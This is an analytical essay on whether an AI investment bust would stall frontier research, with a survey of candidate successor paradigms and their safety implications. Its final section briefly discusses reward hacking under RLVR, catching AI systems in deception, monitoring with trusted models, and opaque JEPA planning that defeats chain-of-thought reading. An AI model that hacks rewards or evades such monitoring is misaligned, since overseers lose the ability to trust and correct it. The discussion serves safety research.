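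Epoch AI, by contrast, expects computing capacity to run short. Both views could be right, because people who use free services take up capacity without paying for it. A shortage at today's prices could become a surplus if companies had to charge what the computing costs. A write-down is also a loss on money a company has already spent. The machines keep working, but their owners become less willing to buy more.

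So far this has been a correction rather than a crash. The broader S&P 500 was still up 7.3% for the year at the end of November (ANI, *Wall Street Struggles in November Amidst Cooling Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Nvidia's shares had lost 26% that month by the 28th, even though its latest quarterly revenue was up 103% from a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation*, 2026). Some of the fall had causes other than AI demand. Nvidia's drop of nearly 8% on 4 December was partly a reaction to a report that it might delay a regulatory filing (Inquisitr, *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide*, 2026).

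Anthropic completed the largest initial share sale on record. On 18 November it priced about 980 million shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70–78, and raised $81.3 billion. Another $26 billion came from Alphabet, Microsoft and four companies that make or design chips, so part of the money came from firms that stand to gain from Anthropic's spending.

*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at just over $97, while American indexes were at seven-month lows. They fell to $73.85 on 25 November and then climbed to a record close of $126 on 4 December, the day the OpenAI report pulled down most other AI shares. A price that rises 70% in less than two weeks is a poor guide to long-term funding. But the sale did raise money, and investors were evidently still willing to back a company they expected to win.

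On 30 November Anthropic postponed training its next large model by six weeks for safety reasons, and its shares rose 16%. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) also mentions an optimistic analyst and Anthropic's inclusion in global share indexes that day, which may have contributed to the rise. A short delay that the company chose is also very different from finding that a larger model is no better, so the episode is only weak evidence of how investors would react to a stall.

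The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed much of OpenAI's trouble on a sluggish start for GPT-6.2, although OpenAI says the model does professional work better and much more cheaply than its predecessor. Better and cheaper models therefore don't guarantee more revenue, because a customer who needs only the same amount of work may pay less.

### When the money fails first

A financial shock could cut training budgets even while the methods still worked. It might begin outside the industry, for example with higher interest rates, or with one large borrower that couldn't repay its debt. In June the analyst Gil Luria described OpenAI and Anthropic as racing to list their shares before Wall Street ran out of capital (Saini and Wang, 2026, *Anthropic moves toward IPO, stepping up race with OpenAI*). OpenAI has since postponed its listing and is now seeking $20 billion from investors at a valuation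 of $1.25 trillion, down from its initial target of at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion.

OpenAI says it has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*, and Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its share sale. Either could pay for many training runs at the current cost of about $500 million each. The danger is to the next generation of data centres, which cost hundreds of times as much.

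Existing contracts would make the cuts worse. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within a year, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) quotes the company's prospectus, which describes investments that "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance". If revenue fell, Anthropic would still owe most of these payments, so it would have to cut spending it hadn't yet committed to, such as on new staff or a larger training system.

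The contracts also secure a lot of computing power for the years ahead. As long as Anthropic can pay, it will have chips for research even if nobody offers it new money. Capabilities might so keep rising for a while after a crash, and a later slowdown could look like a failure of the methods even if a lack of new chips caused it.

### Railways, fibre and chips

Investors have overbuilt before. Britain's railway boom collapsed in 1847 and wiped out thousands of investors. Overbuilt lines also contributed to financial panics in the United States later in the century. Telecommunications companies spent roughly $500 billion on networks in the late 1990s, but by 2001 only a few percent of the fibre in America was in use. WorldCom, Global Crossing and dozens of other companies collapsed, and the Nasdaq had lost almost 80% of its value by 2002.

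The railways and cables outlasted the companies that first owned them. The Business Times points out that later investors bought bankrupt networks for cents on the dollar and did very well, and the fibre now carries internet traffic. Demand for the networks did come, but later than the early investors had expected.

Fibre is still useful if customers arrive ten years late, but today's AI chips will be obsolete within five years. The buildings and power connections would remain, and so would the trained models, which don't wear out and cost almost nothing to copy. A new owner could keep selling access to existing models, but would have to buy new chips to train much larger ones.

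Chips might stay in use longer after a crash than they do now. Owners replace a working chip when a new one does the same job at a lower total cost, including electricity. If falling sales led chipmakers to spend less on research, new chips would improve more slowly and old ones would stay competitive for longer. This would help the owners of old chips but slow the growth of computing power.

### A winter for research or a loss for shareholders?

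The earlier winters hit fields that depended on a few sponsors. AI is now funded by several large cloud companies, thousands of shareholders and millions of users. They are less independent than their number suggests, because they invest in one another and react to the same news. But even if the big four halved their 2026 spending, they would still invest about $350 billion a year, not far below the $410 billion that Tom's Hardware reports for 2025.

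Revenue is the best reason to expect that research would survive a crash. OpenAI and Anthropic currently take in $118 billion a year. If they spent a fifth of that on research, the almost $24 billion would pay for 47 training runs at $500 million each, or 23 if their revenue halved. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon can also afford to wait because they have profitable businesses outside AI. Researchers elsewhere might benefit for a few years, because bankrupt cloud providers would sell chips cheaply and laid-off specialists would look for work.

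Customers who switch to cheaper open models keep using AI. In the late 1980s many companies gave up on expert systems, whereas a business that replaces Claude with an open model still needs chips and engineers. Their demand protects the field more than the leading companies, and losing them as customers could leave nobody able to pay for the most expensive research. Developers who distil stronger models into cheaper ones might also progress more slowly if work at the frontier shrank.

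The case for a research winter is that frontier research has become so expensive. A graduate student could develop a new algorithm on an ordinary computer in 1990, but testing whether a method improves the largest models now takes thousands of chips. A company short of money would probably keep serving paying customers and cut speculative experiments. It would also lose some of its revenue in a crash, because some of its customers are AI start-ups that buy tokens with investors' money.

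Rivalry between the United States and China gives governments a reason to support AI if private funding collapses. Bloomberg reports that competition from Chinese developers is growing, and that shares in one of them, MiniMax, rose almost 50% in early December after it released a well-reviewed model. A crash on Wall Street wouldn't necessarily stop Chinese developers' work. But rivalry with Japan didn't prevent cuts to American AI funding in the 1980s once results had disappointed. Governments might also protect military uses and data centres but not open-ended research.

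A crash as severe as the telecommunications bust would therefore probably slow frontier research for several years without ending most AI research or use. A full winter would require customers to lose interest as well, most likely because AI cost them more than it saved, as expert systems did for many buyers. The evidence on this is still poor. Goldman Sachs analysts found that about two-thirds of executive teams at large American companies had discussed AI on their latest earnings calls, but ANI reports that most had given no specific evidence of higher productivity. These companies may be benefiting in ways they haven't measured, or paying for experiments they would stop in a recession.

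## What could a new paradigm be, and would it need a winter first?

A new paradigm, as the fourth link uses the term, would replace the current method of pretraining on text and then applying reinforcement learning. It probably wouldn't need a winter first, because researchers are already developing several candidates with money raised during the boom. But none of the candidates can yet do nearly as wide a range of work as language models, and some would fit better as additions to current methods.

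### Predicting consequences instead of words

Yann LeCun, the pioneer of convolutional networks, left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models, which predict how an agent's actions will change a situation. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. He has long argued that text leaves out most of what a small child learns by watching and handling things. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes a system that learns both by observing and by acting, and switches between the two using signals it generates itself.

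A world model could try to predict every pixel of the next video frame, but many details, such as the movement of leaves, are unpredictable and irrelevant. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a more abstract description. To control a robot, it works like this:

1. An encoder turns the camera image into a long list of numbers, called a representation.
2. A predictor takes the representation and a proposed action, and estimates the next representation.
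3. Training compares this estimate with the encoder's output for the real next frame, and adjusts the predictor to reduce the difference.
4. To plan, the software encodes a picture of the goal, tries out many sequences of actions in the predictor, and picks the one that ends closest to the goal.
5. The robot carries out the first part of the plan, and the software plans again from the new image.

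If developers train the encoder and predictor together, the encoder can end up giving every image the same representation. The predictions are then always right but useless, because the representations don't distinguish one image from another. Developers prevent this by keeping the encoder fixed or by penalising representations that vary too little across images.

The approach can work with little robot data. The model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) learned mainly from internet video, then from only 62 hours of robot recordings, and could handle objects in new environments when given intermediate goals. It also plans an action in about 16 seconds, compared with about 4 minutes for a model that generates pixels, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026).

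Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, tested whether such models improve with scale. They trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot, including about 15,000 hours of video. They then gave a real robot arm a single picture of the finished task:

| Model | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
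| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The two π models follow written instructions and were trained differently, so the comparison is only rough. They did better on pick and place, the hardest task.

RoboJEPA's prediction error followed a scaling law, L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C), where C is training compute and E is the error floor. With the values fitted for the real robot, the error at 10^22 FLOP is about 0.23 and the floor is 0.218, so even unlimited compute would reduce the error by less than a tenth. Zholus and colleagues conclude that the model is close to saturation with its current data and training budget. But they also lowered the floor by training the predictor to predict further ahead, much as better training recipes raised the ceiling of RLVR.

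Smaller models have improved quickly in simulation. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) built a model with about 17 million parameters that reached its goal 93.5% of the time across ten tasks, compared with 50.9% for an earlier JEPA planner. With goals 100 steps away, success averaged 46.2% on the four tasks they tested, up from 10.9%. The main change was to train the model to produce useful actions as well as predict their consequences.

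A theoretical result from LeCun's group is encouraging but narrow. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a proof that one version of JEPA recovers the true variables behind its observations, such as an object's position, if those variables follow a bell-shaped distribution and the data cover the possibilities evenly. On a simulated robot arm, the model's representation accounted for about 95% of the variation in the true joint angles when the data were evenly spread, but never more than 50% when the data came from an agent pursuing a goal. Most useful behaviour is goal-directed, so recordings of it may be poor training data for this method.

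The evidence for JEPA is modest on tasks that language models also do. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that VL-JEPA, a model for images and text with 1.6 billion parameters, matches the best 2-billion-parameter models at visual understanding and needs 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. That saving is useful, but it doesn't show that JEPA could write software or prove theorems.

### Learning without a training phase

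Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks language models learn from the wrong kind of data, because it teaches them what people would say but not what happens next. RLVR partly answers this objection, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts. But its parameters stop changing when its developer releases it, and Sutton wants an agent that keeps learning for as long as it acts.

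Temporal-difference learning, his best-known method, doesn't wait for a task to end. The agent estimates V, the reward still to come from each situation. After every step it corrects its estimate for the situation it was in, s, using its estimate for the new situation, s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α·[r + V(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is any reward from that step, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the agent puts its chance of success at 50%, takes a step without earning a reward, and then puts its chance at 70%. With α at 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier situation to 52%. The agent gets feedback at every step of a long task, whereas GRPO gives one reward for the whole attempt. But the feedback is only as accurate as the estimates, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a model to estimate the value of unfinished reasoning.

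The most impressive results come from games. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. But games have exact rules and clear winners, and outside them an agent has to keep learning as its tasks change. Ordinary neural networks gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks. In 2023 a team that included Sutton trained a network on 2,000 image-recognition tasks in a row, and its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last. Regularly resetting a few little-used parts of the network prevented most of the decline. This is progress on one obstacle, but an agent that acquires broad knowledge from experience alone is still a long way off.

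### Searching for programs

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. He argues that language models mostly reapply patterns from their training, so they struggle with unfamiliar tasks. His alternative is program synthesis, in which software takes a few examples of a task, searches for a short program that reproduces all of them, and then runs that program on the new case.

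This search runs into the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described. With 50 possible operations at each step, there are about 3.9 × 10^13 eight-step programs, and checking a million a second would take 15 months. If a neural network could narrow each step to three likely operations, only 6,561 programs would remain. Chollet wants to combine the two methods this way.

Language models can already suggest programs to try. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each ARC-AGI puzzle, tested them on the puzzle's examples, and solved 50% of a public set. Chollet later suggested that OpenAI's o3 was searching through something like programs written in ordinary language. Language models improved rapidly on his newest puzzles in 2026, which makes it less likely that program synthesis has to replace these models.

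### Learning from much less data

In the interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks the field is now returning to research, with much larger computers. His main complaint is that models generalise far worse than people. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while Qwen 3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, roughly 360,000 times as many. Sutskever expects current methods to improve for some time and then peter out. He suggested that estimates of future reward, like Sutton's V, could make reinforcement learning more efficient, but he declined to describe his company's approach, so outsiders have no results from it to assess.

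Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, expects the next method to resemble the brain. He thinks most of the human brain starts out knowing very little and learns through a fairly general algorithm, while older regions, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply innate drives that act as rewards. An AI built this way would learn a model of the world, plan with it, and keep learning from the results. Byrnes thinks language models get most of their ability from imitating people, and that this limits how far they can go beyond what people already know.

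Nobody has built such a system, so the main evidence that it is possible is the brain. Byrnes thinks that one high-end gaming computer could probably run it, and that going from the first versions that look impressive to superhuman ones would take very little further research. Both claims are speculative. Researchers have known for decades that brains learn efficiently but still don't know the algorithm.

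### Models that keep learning after release

A smaller change would be to let a language model learn while people use it. Today a model can save notes and earlier conversations, but its parameters stay the same, so it has to reread that material in each new conversation to use it.

In 2025 a team at MIT published SEAL, a method in which a model reads a passage, writes its own training material about it and fine-tunes itself on the result. Reinforcement learning rewards the material that most improves later answers. When the model answered questions without seeing the passage again, its accuracy was 33.5% after training on the passage alone and 47.0% with SEAL. But learning later passages made the model worse at questions about earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

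Storage is another obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so a company can't easily keep a separate copy for each customer. Storing changes to only 0.1% of the parameters would take about a gigabyte per customer, which is manageable.

The candidates differ in how much of the current method they would keep:

| Candidate | Would developers still pretrain on text? | Likely role |
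|---|---|---|
| JEPA world models | LeCun wants to move away from it, but *V-JEPA 2*'s encoder can also feed a language model | Either |
| Sutton's continuous experience | No | Replacement |
| Program synthesis | Probably, since language models are good at suggesting programs | Addition |
| Sutskever's approach | Unknown | Unknown |
| Byrnes's brain-like learning | No | Replacement |
| Learning after release | Yes | Addition |

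The additions look closer to practical use than the replacements. If learning after release restarted progress, companies would probably call it a new paradigm, but most of the current method would remain. The hypothesis would be wrong about its fourth link, even though researchers had needed a new idea.

### Is one rescue evidence for another?

RLVR arrived while people in the industry were saying that pretraining had slowed, with no winter in between. Optimists think that whenever one method reaches diminishing returns, researchers turn to another. The essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts that the next change will take only months.

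A single success should make us only somewhat more confident that the industry can find a new method when it needs one. Suppose it is equally likely that the industry usually has a good method in reserve and finds a replacement 90% of the time, or that it was lucky in 2024 and finds one only 30% of the time. RLVR's success then raises the probability of the first possibility from 50% to 75%, and the chance of finding the next replacement from 60% to 75%.

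Even this may be too generous, because RLVR was added to pretraining and didn't replace it. It is a precedent for a useful extension, but switching to Sutton's or Byrnes's methods would be a much larger change. The last change on that scale, from hand-written rules to neural networks, took decades.

It is also unclear whether pretraining had reached a limit that required a new method. In a reply to *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a forum post about what a crash would mean for AI safety, one commenter argues that companies hardly tried larger models for more than two years after GPT-4. The commenter says the first models to combine a much larger size with up-to-date training were probably Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, in late 2025. If so, companies had paused scaling up pretraining while they waited for better chips, and RLVR improved models during a pause that would have ended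 without it.

The timing of RLVR still counts against the need for a winter. Its main ideas existed before the complaints about pretraining, and OpenAI announced o1 two months before the best-known complaint. The current candidates for a new paradigm also began during a boom. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion and that World Labs, another developer of world models, had recently raised $1 billion. According to LeMagIT, AMI Labs had no product or research results of its own when investors valued it at $3.5 billion. The two funding rounds together equal only about 0.3% of what the four largest technology companies are spending on capital investment in 2026, but they are generous for basic research.

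A winter could therefore hurt the challengers more than the incumbents. AMI Labs' chief executive says the company can't release a product in three months or earn revenue in six, as a typical AI start-up can. If such a company spent $200 million a year, $1.03 billion would last about five years, after which it would need new investors.

### Do breakthroughs use up ideas?

Funding a few challengers may not help much if most researchers work on the same thing. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, they argue that each breakthrough draws researchers towards the winning method and leaves fewer different ideas for the next breakthrough to combine.

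They first measured how unevenly research attention was spread across keywords. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every keyword gets equal attention and approaches 1 when a few get nearly all of it, was flat until 2017 and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% to over 55% in the same period.

They also found that 53.8% of the 918,862 changes in researchers' main subfield were moves into AI. There were only three subfields (AI, systems and theory), so the figure could have been 50% even with no net movement into AI. The result implies a net movement into AI of at least 7.6% of all switches, or about 70,000 over the whole period.

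*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the claim that computer science has narrowed. Topics became more alike almost steadily from 2015 to 2025, as measured by the overlap in words and technical terms between pairs of papers. But the trend began well before large language models and slowed slightly after 2021, so the data don't show a sharper narrowing after the latest breakthrough.

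The evidence that ideas run out is weaker. Lu and colleagues count a noun as an idea once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that standard. They find that the number of active nouns grows after a breakthrough and later falls below an estimated ceiling, more steeply each time. Popular AI (2026) objects in *Study of 7.2 million papers* that researchers can develop new methods using familiar words, and that the data omit unpublished industrial research. The omission matters because OpenAI and its competitors keep many of their methods secret.

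The curve-fitting is also fragile. The formula for the ceiling and later decline has six quantities to estimate, but the period from AlexNet to the Transformer provides only about six yearly counts, so almost any series that short would fit well. Lu and colleagues say the period since 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion.

Their argument about who judges new work is more persuasive. Several conferences now require researchers who submit more papers to review more. In their simulation, 5 scientists out of 100 submit ten times as many papers as the others. Under a strong version of the rule, those five scientists' share of the reviewing rises from about 5% to roughly a third, and accepted papers cluster around the five's tastes. The simulation is deliberately simple, but it illustrates how an unfamiliar method could be hard to publish even if no one intends to suppress it.

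An AI winter would weaken the dominant method's influence on research, as one did in the 1990s, but it would also cut jobs and funding for people working on other methods. Funding a wider range of research during the boom would reduce that influence without those cuts.

### Computers waiting for a method

A promising new method could grow extremely quickly by using existing chips. If a small team shows that an idea works on 100 chips, and a large company then moves it to a data centre with a million, the method's compute grows 10,000-fold without anyone buying a chip. The largest systems have recently grown 3.55-fold a year, and at that pace a 10,000-fold increase would take more than seven years. RLVR also grew quickly at first because it could use existing chips.

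This hardware could stay together after a bust. The commenter who defends pretraining expects a company such as Google to survive and be able to choose from failed competitors' researchers and nearly finished data centres. A leading developer would need 2–4 gigawatts for training by 2030, and about as much again to serve users. The commenter thinks $40–80 billion in annual revenue could pay for this. In that account, a burst bubble might leave compute in 2031 at as little as a third of what it would otherwise have been. That would be a delay of less than a year at the recent pace of growth, or about three years if compute grew only 1.4 times a year.

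Old chips help only if the new method arrives soon, since most will be obsolete within five years. If it takes longer, computation will be cheaper. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year as the year before, it would buy about 29 times as much after ten years.

More hardware also does little for a method that lacks data. The largest RoboJEPA run used 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which the 2026 system in Nesov's estimates could perform in under four minutes, but more compute would barely improve RoboJEPA without more varied robot recordings. A world model might therefore improve only as fast as people can collect data, while a brain-like learner that needed little data could use all the available chips at once.

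### Can AI find its own successor?

AI agents could also shorten the search for a new method. They already succeed at nearly half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks, and METR credits them with most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

The effect depends on which parts of research the agents speed up. Suppose writing code and running experiments take 60% of the time needed to test an idea, and agents make that part ten times faster. The whole test then takes 46% as long, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the agents' part took no time, research would go only 2.5 times as fast. In the replies to *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, one commenter notes that language models were writing half of Google's code, and the post's author guesses that this raised productivity by about 10%, because people still had to review and integrate the code. That exchange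 predates the agents of 2026, but review still takes time.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) examines the idea that each generation of AI could build a better one faster than the last. He estimates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest to sustain itself. In a simple model, feedback at its current strength means that every 10% improvement in AI leads to a further improvement of 1–2%, then to smaller ones that together add an extra 11–25% rather than growing without limit. That is well below the doubling METR reported at Anthropic, though part of the doubling may have been catching up. Naam acknowledges that better data could prove him wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

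Neither estimate is much evidence about finding a new paradigm. Agents work best when they can check a result, and a lower loss or a higher benchmark score is easy to check. A new method usually scores worse than the established one at first, so an automated search that keeps only immediate improvements would discard it. METR also found models much weaker at judgement than at coding. For now, AI research by AI seems more likely to extend the current method than to replace it, so it makes a stall less likely but would help less once one had begun.

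If the models stalled, their help with research would stop improving too, but trained models would still be available after a crash. Even a smaller group of researchers could use them to test unusual ideas, an advantage no earlier generation had in an AI winter.

### Why the order of events matters for safety

A stall would give safety researchers more time. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* counts this as the main benefit of a bust, along with the chance to use language models for safety research. It also predicts that warnings about AI would lose credibility. Companies have used talk of dangerous, human-level AI to attract investment, so after a crash many people would dismiss the warnings as marketing. Funders would leave the field and fewer talented students would enter it.

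The post suggests that safety researchers prepare in advance by pointing to harm that AI already causes, working more closely with people who study present-day AI ethics, and criticising companies that exaggerate. They could also try to work out why language models had fallen short, to help them recognise a method that wouldn't. The post was written before most of the gains of 2026, which weaken its claim that the best models were improving only slowly outside coding. Its advice about a financial crash doesn't depend on that claim.

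The commenters disagree about how much would change. One, whose median forecast for human-level AI is about ten years away, expects it to come from language models with other things added. They list learning after release, long-term planning and reliability among the unsolved problems, and think one or two might need an additional paradigm. If that is right, most current safety research would stay relevant. The post's author thinks language models still fail on problems unlike their training, and sees about a 20% chance that scaling will keep bringing major improvements.

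Byrnes's scenario is more worrying because the extra time might end suddenly. Suppose progress stalls for ten years, and a small group then discovers a method that goes from being a curiosity to producing a superhuman system within a year. Society would have had a decade to prepare, but researchers would have only a year to study the dangerous kind of system. If language models reached the same level gradually over five years, researchers would have less time in total but could test each generation. Rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute would also miss a method that needed very little.

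How much current safety work would carry over depends on the successor. Tests of what a system can do, secure environments to run it in, and methods for catching it in deception don't require the system to be a language model. A trusted language model could also help monitor a different kind of AI. Reading a model's chain of thought is the clearest example of a technique that might become useless. *From Generation to Simulation* points out that JEPA produces no readable output while it plans, only lists of numbers.

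JEPA's goal is explicit, since the planner minimises a quantity that its developers define. LeCun regards this as a safety advantage because developers can add limits to the goal. Byrnes has argued that nobody knows how to write a goal that would make a very capable planner pursue what people want. He also thinks that language models behave tolerably largely because they imitate people, and that a system that learned mainly from rewards would lack that protection. RLVR already moves language models some way towards learning from rewards, and the reward hacking it produces lets researchers study a milder version of the problem now.

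Models that learn after release would create a different problem, because developers would have to keep testing them for as long as they were in use. A developer can test today's model before release and know that customers will receive the same parameters. If the parameters kept changing, a model could pass every test and later pick up a harmful habit from its users or its work. Yet learning after release would be one of the smaller departures from the current method.
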